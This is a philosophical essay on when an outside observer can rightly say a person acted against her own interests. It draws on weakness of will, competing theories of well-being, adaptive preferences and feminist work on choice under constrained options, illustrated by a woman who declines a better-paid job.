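# Acting against one's own interests: choice under constraint and the judgement of outside observers

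## What the claim says, and what else could explain a puzzling choice

A person acts against her own interests when she could have done something else that would have made her life go better. People mostly say this about others, such as a wife who defers to her husband in everything, a poor family that borrows at a ruinous interest rate, workers who put up with bad conditions, or voters who back a party that will cut their benefits. Scholars argue over the same cases. Feminist philosophers ask whether women who accept an unequal marriage do so freely, political theorists ask why subordinate groups so seldom rebel, and economists ask how well a person's choices indicate her welfare. These debates depend on what the claim means and how anyone but the person herself could know that it is true.

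Suppose Marta keeps the books for a builders' merchant in a small town, where she lives with her husband and two children, a few streets from her mother. A firm in a city three hours away offers her similar work for a third more pay. She turns it down. Her brother hears about it later and says she has acted against her own interests.

### The terms

A person's *interest*, or her good, is whatever would make her life go better for her. Philosophers disagree about what that is. Candidates include material comfort, getting what one wants and a happy state of mind.

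A person's *preference* is her ranking of one option above another, whether or not she acts on it. The everyday word is looser, and Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four uses: to prefer something can mean to enjoy it more, to judge it better, to give it an advantage (as when an employer "prefers" local applicants), or simply to choose it. He argues that economists mostly mean the second, and should mean a ranking based on every consideration the person thinks relevant. He defended this view against critics in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024). In this sense, Marta's preference for staying already reflects her worries about her mother and her ideas of what a wife owes her husband, which makes it a doubtful measure of what is good for Marta alone. A person's *values* are what she cares about on reflection, and they too can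 include things other than her own welfare.

Her *option set* is the courses of action really open to her, along with the harms or losses each would bring. Other people can change it. In *coercion*, someone threatens to make her worse off unless she does what he demands. A robber who demands her money or her life, for example, takes away the option of keeping both. *Oppression* is a lasting social arrangement that unjustly narrows or worsens the options of a group's members, and it can work without anyone making a threat. Frye (2013), in *Oppression*, traces the word to the root "press" and describes the double bind as the typical experience of oppression. In a double bind, a person has very few options, and every one exposes her to "penalty, censure or deprivation".

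*Agency* is the capacity to act for reasons of one's own. The man who hands the robber his wallet has it, because he sees his options and takes the less bad one. *Autonomy*, or self-government, requires more, and philosophers dispute how much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the usual requirements into competence (the person can reason and control herself) and authenticity (the desires she acts on are in some sense hers). Uma Narayan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, requires little. On her account, a normal adult chooses autonomously unless she has a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or someone is literally coercing her. Marta passes that test easily. On stricter accounts, whether she chooses autonomously depends on how she came to want what she wants.

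*Paternalism* is interfering with a person, or overriding her choice, for her own good. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* has three conditions: the act interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the person interfering does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. A brother who merely thinks Marta has made a mistake is not acting paternalistically, but he would be if he wrote to the firm in her name to accept.

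### Three claims in one

The brother's charge has three parts. With S for the person, A for what she did and B for the alternative, they are:

1. S did A.
2. B would have been better for S than A.
3. S could have done B.

The charge is true only if all three are, and he can be wrong about any of them.

He could be wrong even about the first point, what she did. He knows only that she had an offer and is still in her old job. She may have asked the firm to hold the post until her elder child finishes school, or used the offer to get a raise where she is. In either case, "turned down a better-paid job" would be a poor description of what she did.

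Most of the difficulty lies in the second part. More pay makes a job better in only one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) begins with Julie, who knowingly takes the more expensive of two options, say a week in Paris over a week in Peoria. This isn't odd, because a holiday can cost more and still be better overall. The brother has to compare the two lives as wholes, including the salary after city rent, the free childcare Marta's mother now provides, the friends, and the longer commute. He has to judge which life is better for Marta, rather than for somebody with his tastes. He also has to decide whether he means better as things turned out or better given what she could have known at the time. If the firm goes bankrupt next spring, her refusal will have been lucky, but it may still have been foolish given what she could have known when she made it.

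On the third part of the claim, Marta is physically free to get on the train, but suppose her husband has said that he will stay where he is and keep the children. Then she can take the job only without the children, and the option her brother has in mind, the job with the children, was never available. We can say either that she could not have done B, or that B, once we include what she would have to give up, would not have been better for her. In practice, the observer overlooks what she would give up, both in judging whether she could have done B and in judging whether it would have been better for her.

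Even where all three parts hold, they leave open why she did it, and whether there was any fault in her reasoning.

### Seven readings of one refusal

The brother may be wrong about her options. Besides having a husband who will not move, Marta may face a double bind of the kind Frye describes. If she goes, the town will say that she dragged her children away from their grandmother for money, and if she stays, her employer will consider her unambitious and pass her over. Refusing may be her best option, in which case the charge is false.

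The brother may instead be wrong about what she values. He would have taken the money, but she has had the same four friends since school, sings with them on Thursdays and would not swap that for a bigger flat. The charge that she acted against her own interests is again false, at least on any theory of well-being that gives weight to what a person cares about. Someone who counted only income and health could still side with the brother.

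Another possibility is that Marta is misinformed. She thought the post was a one-year contract when it was permanent, and she would have accepted had she known. In that case the brother is right, and he can correct her mistake by telling her. Writers on paternalism rely heavily on the difference between mistakes about facts, like Marta's, and mistakes about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float with a man who jumps because he values spontaneity. A "weak" paternalist would restrain only the first.

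Or she is weak-willed. She concluded that she ought to accept and wrote to decline all the same.

Marta may also have knowingly given up some of her own good for the sake of her mother, who is getting frail. The economist Amartya Sen, in a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), distinguishes two kinds of concern for others. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you ill, your concern is *sympathy*, and helping them also helps you. If it leaves you feeling no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is *commitment*. If Marta stays because she would lie awake in the city worrying, she stays partly for her own sake. If she would be perfectly happy there but stays because she thinks she owes it to her mother, she has acted against her own interests in the plain sense of the words, without making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia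 of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) concludes that, because people choose for reasons like these, it does not seem possible to tie preferences closely to both welfare and choice.

Her circumstances may also have shaped what she wants. Where she grew up, husbands moved for work and wives did not, and moving for a job of her own has never appealed to her. This would be an adaptive preference, one she formed in response to limited options and would not otherwise have had. The case is awkward for the brother because he has no missing fact to supply, and she will tell him sincerely that she has what she wants.

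The last possibility is that refusing makes sense for Marta but is part of a pattern that harms every woman in her position. Employers in the city notice that married women from the small towns turn them down, and stop making them offers. This is a collective action problem, because each woman had good reason to refuse but their refusals together leave them all with fewer offers. Marta's brother would then be right that there is a problem, even though he is wrong about her.

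Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the letter to the firm would read the same whichever ones applied. Marta may have thought the post was temporary because nobody tells the women in her office about permanent ones, and she may have felt no urge to check because she never pictured herself leaving.

### Weakness of will

In the version where Marta is weak-willed, she went through the figures, talked to her husband, who was willing to move, and concluded that taking the job was best. On the last evening, with the packing and the goodbyes ahead of her, she wrote to decline. Philosophers call her conclusion her *better judgement*, meaning only her judgement about which option is better overall. Acting against it freely and intentionally is weakness of will, or *akrasia*.

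In Plato's *Protagoras* (1924, in Lamb's translation), Socrates denies that anyone knowingly chooses what is worse for him. Most people, he says, think that passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave, and when someone who knew better does wrong, they say that pleasure overcame him. Socrates first gets them to admit that they call a pleasure bad only because of what follows it, such as disease or poverty, and that they call surgery or military service good only because it later brings relief or pleasure. By "good", then, they mean what is pleasant on balance. Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "good" in their explanation, so that a man does what he knows is bad because the good overcame him. Since the good he gets is smaller than the bad he takes on, he has knowingly made a losing exchange. Socrates finds this ridiculous and argues instead that the man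 measured wrongly, because pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger when they are near. He calls being overcome by pleasure "ignorance in the highest degree" and says that no one willingly goes after what he thinks evil.

If Socrates is right, weakness of will is a kind of error. On this view, Marta misjudged the relative size of the packing and the salary because the packing was next week and the salary was years away. But his argument assumes that the good is the same as the pleasant, which Protagoras hesitates to accept. He also dismisses as absurd the idea that someone would knowingly make a bad trade, though most people believe this happens.

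In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts", but he partly agrees with it. He argues that a person can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep, mad or drunk does, and that strong desire has much the same effect. Someone may believe that she should not taste sweet things, and also that sweet things are pleasant and that this thing is sweet. When she has an appetite for it, she acts on the thought of the sweet thing in front of her and does not act on the prohibition. She may recite the prohibition while she eats, but Aristotle likens this to a drunk man reciting verses of Empedocles. He thinks desire overcomes her perception of the particular case but never knowledge in the full sense, and to that extent he thinks Socrates was right.

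The comparison with drunkenness fits some cases badly. J. L. Austin imagined taking two segments of an ice-cream bombe that had been divided into one segment for each person at High Table. He does this without snatching or losing control of himself, and he wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Marta's letter may also have been calm and polite.

Donald Davidson's paper of 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, gave the problem its modern form. By his definition a person acts weakly if she does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The trouble is that two plausible principles seem to make this impossible:

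- If she wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she does either one intentionally.
- If she judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than y.

Marta judged that accepting was better, which implies that she wanted it more and would be expected to accept. Davidson was nonetheless certain that people do act against their own judgement, as she did.

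Davidson's solution depends on the phrase "all things considered". Deliberation begins with judgements such as "in light of the salary, going is better" and "in light of my friends, staying is better". Neither settles the question alone. "In light of everything I think relevant, going is better" has the same form but takes in more reasons. It is still a judgement relative to those reasons, and a person can hold it without drawing the flat conclusion "going is better". A detective can likewise see that all his evidence points to the colonel without yet concluding that the colonel did it. The two principles apply only to flat conclusions, and Marta stopped short of one, so she did not contradict herself. She did break what Davidson calls the principle of continence, the rule that one should do what one judges best on all the available relevant reasons. She had a reason for declining, but not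 one she thought good enough to decline rather than accept, and in that sense she acted irrationally.

Most later philosophers think this leaves out the hardest cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next day. Sam concludes outright that it would be best to stop, says so, and keeps drinking. Such a man seems entirely possible, but Davidson has to deny that he exists. The obvious repair is to loosen the second principle, as Alfred Mele does, by allowing that a reward close at hand can move a person out of proportion to the value she places on it. This keeps Socrates' observation about near and distant goods but drops his conclusion that the person must be ignorant.

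This is the easy case for an observer. Marta's brother needs no theory of what is good for her and no special insight into her values, because she compared the options herself, with better information than his, and reached the same conclusion. If he asks her the next morning, she will say that she should have taken the job. But if her circumstances have shaped her preferences, he has to overrule her own judgement of what is best for her.

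The case is harder if weakness of will is something other than acting against one's present judgement. Richard Holton took it to be giving up a resolution too readily. He first claimed that this alone is what ordinary speakers mean by the phrase, a claim that *What in the world is weakness of will?* calls rash. If Marta resolved in spring to take the next good offer, but in autumn talks herself into thinking that the town suits her better, she is weak in Holton's sense, even though she would tell her brother on the evening she declines that he is wrong.

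Even if Marta plainly agrees with her brother, her agreement proves less than he might hope. R. M. Hare, who sided with Socrates, noted that people say "I know I ought to" when they mean only that most people would say they ought to, and Marta may be humouring him. Her better judgement also covers everything she cares about, including her duties. If she had concluded that she ought to stay for her mother's sake and then taken the job for the money, she would have been just as weak-willed and quite possibly better off.

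A person's better judgement can also be mistaken. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who has always thought it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. If Emily quits on impulse, she acts against her better judgement but does what she has most reason to do, because her talents lie elsewhere. Marta's reluctance on that last evening may likewise have been a response to something about the move that she had left out of her figures.

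## What makes something in a person's interest

Whether Marta would have been better off in the city depends partly on what constitutes *well-being*, the philosophers' term for how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective lists. Desire theorists disagree about whether to go by what people actually want or by what they would want if they knew more. Marta's brother would need to know different things about her under each of the four resulting views.

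### Enjoyment

Hedonists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that she enjoys it. *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (Sumner 1996) describes this as a matter of whether a person experiences her life, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. By this standard, Marta acted against her interests if she would have enjoyed those years more in the city. She may have guessed wrong about how she would feel there, or guessed right and stayed for her mother's sake. Her sense of duty does not itself count, but any satisfaction she gets from seeing her mother every day does.

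To judge whether Marta would enjoy another life more, her brother would have to know how both lives feel from the inside. Marta knows best how her own life feels, but she has never lived the other one, and if he moved to the city himself ten years ago, he may know more about it than she does. An outsider can therefore be right about someone's interests when she is mistaken, but he cannot infer from an unequal arrangement alone that she is badly off. For a hedonist, a wife who defers to her husband in everything and enjoys her life is doing well, and has acted against her interests only if she would have enjoyed some other life more.

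The usual objection is that people care about more than how their lives feel. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they liked while they believed it was real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in. A more ordinary case is a woman whose husband has been secretly unfaithful for years. She may enjoy her marriage as much as a woman whose husband is loyal, but few of us would say it was going as well for her.

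### Getting what one wants

One explanation of why the deceived wife is worse off is that she wants a faithful husband and does not have one. Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, whether or not one notices. In the simplest version, something is good for a person if and only if she wants it. This version fails because people can want things that are bad for them and have no desire for things that would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage is doomed. Sobel also supposes that he has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it if he tried it.

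Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, calls the simple version Life Preferentism when it is applied to whole lives. On this view, one life is better for someone than another if and only if she prefers it. An observer then needs to know only how the person ranks her options, but he will rarely find that she has acted against her interests. If Marta prefers to stay, staying is best for her, even if she prefers it only because she mistakes a permanent post for a temporary one. About the only way she could act against her interests is through weakness of will, by ranking the job first and still turning it down.

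The mistake about the contract is easy to deal with by counting only the preferences she would have if she knew the facts, but self-sacrifice is harder to deal with.

### The father and the insurance policy

In 1980 Mark Overvold described a man who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive private college. He has little money but a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself, making it look like an accident, and all four sons finish college and lead happy lives. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, he could not have paid for college, and his sons would have had decent but less rewarding lives. The father would have felt guilty from time to time, but he would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life, and he knew all this when he chose.

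He plainly gave up a good life of his own for his sons. Yet he preferred the life he chose, with full information, so Life Preferentism implies that it was the better life for him and that he sacrificed nothing. Overvold's objection applies to every such case. Self-sacrifice requires a person to act voluntarily, know what she is doing, and end up worse off than she could have been. But if she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants, and if she also knows what she is doing, what she most wants is best for her on this theory. She therefore cannot end up worse off. Amartya Sen had already made a similar complaint, calling the result "definitional egoism". The theory would also implausibly imply that Marta sacrifices nothing in the version of her story where she would be happy in the city and stays only because she thinks she owes it to her mother.

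Overvold's own remedy was to count only desires that in some way involve the person herself. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, such as a parent's desire that her children do well or a fan's desire that his team win.

Heathwood compares the lives by how often the person gets or fails to get what she wants at the time, weighted by how strongly she wants it, rather than by which life she prefers. The father's short life includes the great satisfaction of his sons' education and the frustrations of dying. If he lives longer, he feels recurring guilt but also gets other things he wants for several decades. The longer life can easily have the better balance, so he can prefer and choose the life that is worse for him. The theory doesn't need to restrict which desires count.

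Heathwood rejects the possible objection that everyone who vividly saw that one life contained far more satisfaction would prefer that life. People put off going to the dentist even when they know they will be sorry. Preferring the less satisfying life is not always a failing, either. He imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In the first, she will want decadence and get it while everyone else is miserable. In the second, she will toil and hate it while everyone else flourishes. She knows that she would get more of what she wanted in the first life, but she cannot bring herself to choose it.

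Heathwood's theory has more difficulty with a sacrifice that lasts only an evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. If she wants to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, it may seem that she gets more of what she wants there and gives nothing up. Heathwood replies that we have to count the desires she would have had at the disco, such as for a particular song or partner, and these may well have been stronger than any she had while serving soup. The critic can stipulate that she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, but then it is no longer obvious that the disco would have been better for her.

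I find the reply convincing as a defence of the theory, but it makes an observer's work much harder, because Marta's present ranking no longer determines which life is better for her. Her brother has to estimate what she would come to want in the city, including the company of friends she has not met, and how often she would get what she wanted. People also come to want much of what they have, so a life can score well merely because the person has got used to it. This is one reason writers worry about adaptive preferences.

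### The fully informed adviser

Other desire theorists still rely on a person's own verdict on her life, but they use the verdict she would give if she were better informed and reasoned better. Shemmer (2011) sets out the steps in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The first is to ask what someone would want if she had full information about an option, which rules out a man's desire for a drug he wants only because he does not know its long-term effects. But she must also know about the alternatives, understand what she learns, have experienced what the options are like, and reason well about means to her ends. By this point she has become a different person, and her desires may have little to do with the original person's good. For example, if an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems, his wish to tackle a hard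 problem tells us little about what would be good for the labourer.

Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is what her fully informed and rational self would want her actual self to want, when thinking about her actual situation. For example, an adviser who has acquired a taste for fine wine may still not want her actual self, who cannot tell it from ordinary wine, to spend money on it. On this view, people act against their interests whenever they pursue something other than what their adviser would want for them, and they can do so constantly without suspecting it. To say this of Marta, her brother would have to know what a fully informed Marta would want for the Marta who keeps the books.

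David Enoch doubts that a desire theorist can justify correcting people's desires. We charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, Enoch argues, correcting someone's desires makes sense only if they are supposed to track an existing fact about what is good for her. Sobel answers with the example of an ice-cream tasting. The organisers have people cleanse their palates between flavours so that they respond to what each one really tastes like, and nobody has to assume that there is a right answer beyond their liking it. He adds that a theorist who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose wishes, as critics often complain, we can know so little about.

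The tasting works because trying one flavour barely changes how people experience the next. Lives are different, as Sobel had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). In *Against utilitarianism*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a contributor called gwern breaks his argument into steps. Suppose the adviser has to live each possible life to know what it is like. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she knows too much to live the later ones as the real person would. If she forgets each life before beginning the next, she judges every life from within it, and her judgements may contradict one another.

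Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and one of determined insensitivity. Whichever she chooses, she will develop some sensibilities and lose others. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only how hard such an adviser is to imagine, and that the problem disappears if the adviser needs to know only as much as the person herself could take in. One of the forum's readers suggests another reply, that two lives are incomparable if different informed selves would recommend different ones. That may well be true, but if neither life would have been better for Marta, her brother's charge is false.

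Marta would be much the same person as a bookkeeper in the town or in the city, so one adviser could probably speak for both versions of her. The objection is more serious in the kind of case where outsiders most want an adviser, such as that of a woman brought up to serve her husband, whose alternative life would have made her into someone else.

The desires that feminist philosophers call *deformed* raise a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) lists several marks of them: they form in response to unjust conditions, satisfying them tends to benefit the unjust social order more than the person, and they typically involve deception about what she wants or what is good for her. The standard example is Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who seldom forms interests of her own and, when she does, ranks them below her husband's. Even if she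 knew everything about wages, divorce law and how other women live, she might still want to serve him, because her desire need not rest on a mistake about any of these things.

Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that the usual requirements of full information and a sound mind do not rule out deformed desires. She adds a requirement inspired by Kant, that the agent appreciate that she is worth as much as anyone else, and argues that such an agent would find it irrational to adopt these desires. This may well exclude the Deferential Wife's desire to serve. But the value of equal worth does not come from the wife's own desires, so the theory is no longer built only on what she wants.

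Railton's adviser also needs some standard for deciding what to want for his actual self. Shemmer compares him to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We learn something about John's good from this wish, but nothing about his neighbour's. The adviser might likewise want a life of leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual self. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because to be benevolent is to promote someone's well-being, which is what we were trying to define.

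### Goods that do not depend on wanting

An objective-list theorist avoids these problems by naming things that are good for a person whether or not she wants them, such as friendship and knowledge. Martha Nussbaum's best-known proposal lists *capabilities*, things people should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and getting an education. She uses it mainly to argue about what governments owe their citizens. Because a capability is an opportunity, a woman who does not want a career still has this good if a career is open to her, and lacks it if none is.

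On an objective-list theory, a person acts against her interests if she chooses a life with less of what is on the list, however content she is and however carefully she chose. An observer needs to know little about her mind, but he needs the right list and a way to weigh its items against each other. Marta's case is mostly about weighing, since her brother can point to the money and what it would buy, while she can point to four old friends and her mother.

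Nussbaum's clearest examples are severely malnourished women she spoke to in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. She reports that they apparently felt no anger about this before a government programme came to the village, but protested to the local authorities afterwards. Nussbaum thinks the programme challenged their entrenched preferences on the basis of an idea of good human functioning. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks no such idea is necessary. She defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information, so a person can be wrong about her own preferences. Someone who enrols in Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may prefer Sanskrit. On her account, the villagers likewise preferred clean water all along and needed to learn that they could get it.

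Baber and an objective-list theorist agree that the women were better off with clean water. They would disagree about a woman who knew all about it, could have it for free, and still did not want it. Baber would have to say that she prefers to go without, while the objective-list theorist could say that she is harming herself.

### A good that leaves a person cold

Many philosophers think this gives the list too much authority. Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might not engage her in any way, even if she were rational and aware. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion shames her. It would be absurd to tell her that work, family and religion are still good for her.

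This requirement can be more or less demanding, depending on what counts as engaging her. In one version, which Fanciullo takes from Dale Dorsey, nothing is good for a person unless she values that very thing. Fanciullo thinks this is too strict. Babies and cats do not seem to value anything in the relevant sense, yet health is good for them. He also imagines a man who spends his days eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment but does not value enjoyment. The man's life still seems better than one spent staring blankly at a wall.

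Fanciullo therefore requires only that having the good involve some positive feeling connected with it. Being moved to act is not enough. Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, without wanting to hear anything or seeing any point in it. Nobody would say that turning on each radio makes his life better. *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (Heathwood, 2019) likewise distinguishes genuine attraction to something from a mere disposition to try to get it.

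An objective-list theorist can accept Fanciullo's version fairly easily. Friendship can be good for someone who says she does not value it, because she has had joy and affection from her friends. The theorist has to give up only the claim that a friendship in which someone feels nothing at all is good for that person in itself, which seems a small loss. She could also reject the requirement, as Sarch (2010) does. He considers five arguments by Rosati that something can be good for a person only if she can care about it, and concludes that none of them works. A theorist who follows him can keep any good she likes on the list, but she then has to explain to Ann why Ann's complete indifference does not matter.

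### The dilemma

Whichever theory he prefers, an observer who says that someone acted against her interests faces the same difficulty. With S, A and B standing for the same things as in the brother's charge, it goes as follows:

1. To say that S acted against her interests, the observer has to judge that B would have been better for S than A.
2. Whether B is better for S either depends on her values or does not.
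3. If it does, he has to find out what her values are, and his main evidence is what she says and does.
4. What she did was choose A, and if asked she will defend it, which is evidence that A fits her values better than B.
5. If it does not depend on her values, he owes her a justification that she has reason to accept.
6. So he must either outweigh the evidence of her own choice or justify to her a standard that she may not share.

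The division between theories that depend on a person's values and theories that do not is not sharp, because the second kind can still depend on other facts about her. A hedonist does not need to know what Marta values, but he does have to ask her how she feels. A list theorist who accepts that a good must engage the person has to show both that friendship belongs on the list and that Marta would get something out of it.

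What else her brother knows about Marta can outweigh the evidence of this one decision. If she has talked for ten years about getting out of the town, her refusal looks more like nerves than attachment to her choir. If she thought the post was temporary, her refusal is weak evidence of how she ranks a permanent one. But if everything she says and does suggests that she wants to stay, he can hardly explain all of it away and still claim to rely on her values.

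The requirement of a justification is more open to dispute. A tumour is bad for a patient even if nobody can persuade her that she has one, so a claim about someone's good could be true without being justifiable to her. But without a justification, the observer has no reason to trust his list over hers and no standing to press it on her. Shemmer makes a similar demand of Railton's adviser. He writes that if advice cannot be justified even in principle to someone whom the person would be rational to trust, it "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". This does not require the person herself to agree. The patient may not follow the oncologist's reasoning, but it is enough that her sister, a nurse, can.

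Clean water passes this test easily, because almost anything a villager cares about, from her children to her prayers, goes better if she is not ill. A third more pay passes less easily, because Marta can ask what the money is for, and her brother may answer with a list of things she already has. An objective standard is therefore most useful to an outsider when people lack what nearly every life requires, and much less useful when they are choosing between two tolerable lives.

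### Whether idealisation is a way out

Appealing to the adviser seems to let Marta's brother set aside what she says and does now without imposing his own standard, because the adviser is Marta herself, only better informed.

But he cannot consult the adviser, so he has to work out what she would want. He can start only from the actual Marta's desires, which he knows from her words and choices, and must then predict how they would change under conditions that nobody has ever been in. If he makes the adviser benevolent, or has her appreciate her equal worth, he can predict more, but he has supplied those values himself and must justify them to Marta. Steven Lukes's test for real interests, what people would want if they were free of the power over them, involves the same kind of guess.

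Even a correct prediction of what a person's informed self would want may not establish what is good for that person. Shemmer imagines a man whose informed self converts to a religion, which the information permits but does not require, and now wants his actual self to convert too. The actual man has no good reason to convert, even if he hears of the recommendation. Rosati makes a related point about motivation, which Norlin compares to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself would want it. Shemmer responds by letting the informed self recommend only what it could justify to the actual person, but he concludes that what is left falls short of what we ordinarily mean by someone's good.

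Idealisation works when the correction is small and someone can check it. Marta's brother can say that she would have accepted the post had she known it was permanent, because he can tell her and see what she does. The village programme in Andhra Pradesh was a similar test, though Nussbaum would say it changed what the women wanted, and Baber would say it only told them what they could have. If Marta learns that the post is permanent and still declines, her brother can claim that she would accept if she knew even more, but then nothing she does will count as evidence against him.

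## Choosing sensibly from bad options

Some choices that look self-defeating are the best available. A woman who stays in a bad marriage may have considered the alternatives carefully and found them worse. If so, the problem is her options, and her reasoning and values may be sound. Several feminist writers prefer this explanation to ones that fault the woman, partly because it treats her as someone who can judge her own situation.

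### Prisoners and dupes

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two stereotypes of women in other cultures. The *prisoner of patriarchy* follows her society's customs only because others force her to. The *dupe of patriarchy* accepts those customs completely. People who imagine a prisoner assume that other women feel as they themselves would in the same place, while those who imagine a dupe assume that other women are nothing like them. Either way, they suppose that all the women of a culture respond to it alike.

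Narayan's main counterexample to the view that women who follow restrictive customs are dupes is the Pirzada women, members of a Sufi community in India who live in purdah (the seclusion of women from men outside the family) and wear the burqa outdoors. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains because they cannot see, and they joke that they look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling and the freedom to shop or visit relatives, and they call themselves "frogs in a well" because they hear so little of what goes on around them.

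But these women are not prisoners either. Many feel that the burqa is part of who they are and would be more uncomfortable in public without it. A woman can also throw it on over her old housework clothes. She can tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema with a friend instead, and he will not recognise her if he passes her in the street. These women also care about their reputations and what the family elders think of them.

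Narayan says that a woman in this position chooses a "bundle of elements", some of which she wants and some of which she doesn't, and that she has no power to separate them. A Pirzada woman might like the good reputation without the heat of the burqa, but nobody offers her that. By Narayan's minimal test, her choice is still autonomous. The women's complaints are good evidence that they see the costs but weaker evidence that they weigh them well, since someone who has worn a burqa from girlhood may feel at ease in it for that reason alone.

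### What a woman gets in return

Narayan calls this kind of compliance "bargaining with patriarchy", which is also the title of an earlier paper by Kandiyoti (1988). Kandiyoti uses "patriarchal bargain" for the rules that govern dealings between men and women in a society, which both sides go along with but may also contest. Women usually bargain from the weaker position, and she argues that how they bargain depends on what the rules offer them.

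In much of sub-Saharan Africa, wives largely support themselves and their children, often by farming or trading on their own account. A rice scheme in Gambia gave irrigated land and credit only to men, assuming their wives would work for nothing. Instead, the husbands had to pay them wages or lend them a plot. In the rainy season, when the women could grow their own rice in the swamps, the men had to wait for days when their wives were free. In a Kenyan settlement where wives had no plots of their own and no control over their husbands' earnings, many left.

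Kandiyoti contrasts this with what she calls classic patriarchy, found in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, and South and East Asia. There a girl marries young into a household run by her husband's father. She brings no land, and she ranks below all the men and below her mother-in-law. If she has sons, though, they will support her in old age and she will have authority over their wives. Women in this system tend to follow its rules and enforce them on the young. Kandiyoti thinks they are holding men to their side of a deal, "protection in exchange for submissiveness and propriety".

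An observer who saw only the first years of such a marriage would misjudge it, because the woman's hardships come early and the benefits come late, if at all. Once young men could earn their own living and choose their own wives, older women lost the obedient daughters-in-law they had been waiting for, though their choice had been reasonable when they made it. Kandiyoti cites Margery Wolf's figures from China, where suicide had been most common among young women, especially new brides, but from the 1930s rose sharply among women over 45.

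Women in these examples resist where they stand to gain from it, as one would expect if they are weighing their options. However, the two regions differ in many other ways, and Kandiyoti offers only a sketch. She also does not think calculation explains everything. Women grow up under these bargains, which shape "the more unconscious aspects" of how they see themselves, and the prospect of becoming a mother-in-law encourages them to internalize the system.

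### Larry and Lisa

In *Oppression by Choice*, Cudd (1994) leaves out upbringing to see how much unequal options can explain without it. Her imaginary couple, Larry and Lisa, are about 25 and have the same talents, education and work experience. They plan to marry and have children. Neither thinks of housework as women's work, but both believe that children do best when one parent specialises in looking after them. The only relevant difference is that men earn more. Cudd cites figures from 1984, when American women earned about 64 per cent of what men did. The gap has since narrowed. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, reports that women earned about 80 per cent of what men did per hour in 2019.

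Cudd describes the couple in words, but invented figures make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose Larry can earn $50,000 a year and Lisa $40,000, which is 20 per cent less. Suppose also that ten years of paid work raise what a person can earn by 30 per cent, and ten years at home cut it by 20 per cent.

| | Family income at the start | What Larry could earn after ten years | What Lisa could earn after ten years |
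|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa stays at home | $50,000 | $65,000 | $32,000 |
| Larry stays at home | $40,000 | $40,000 | $52,000 |

If they decide by family income, Lisa stays at home, because they are $10,000 a year better off that way. Ten years later Larry can earn twice as much as she can, and this matters even if they never separate. Cudd argues that each partner's power in a marriage depends largely on how well he or she would do if it ended. Larry can insist that Lisa do most of the housework, or that she be the one to miss work when a child is ill, and she has little to threaten him with. By now she is also better at the housework, so it will seem efficient for her to keep doing it.

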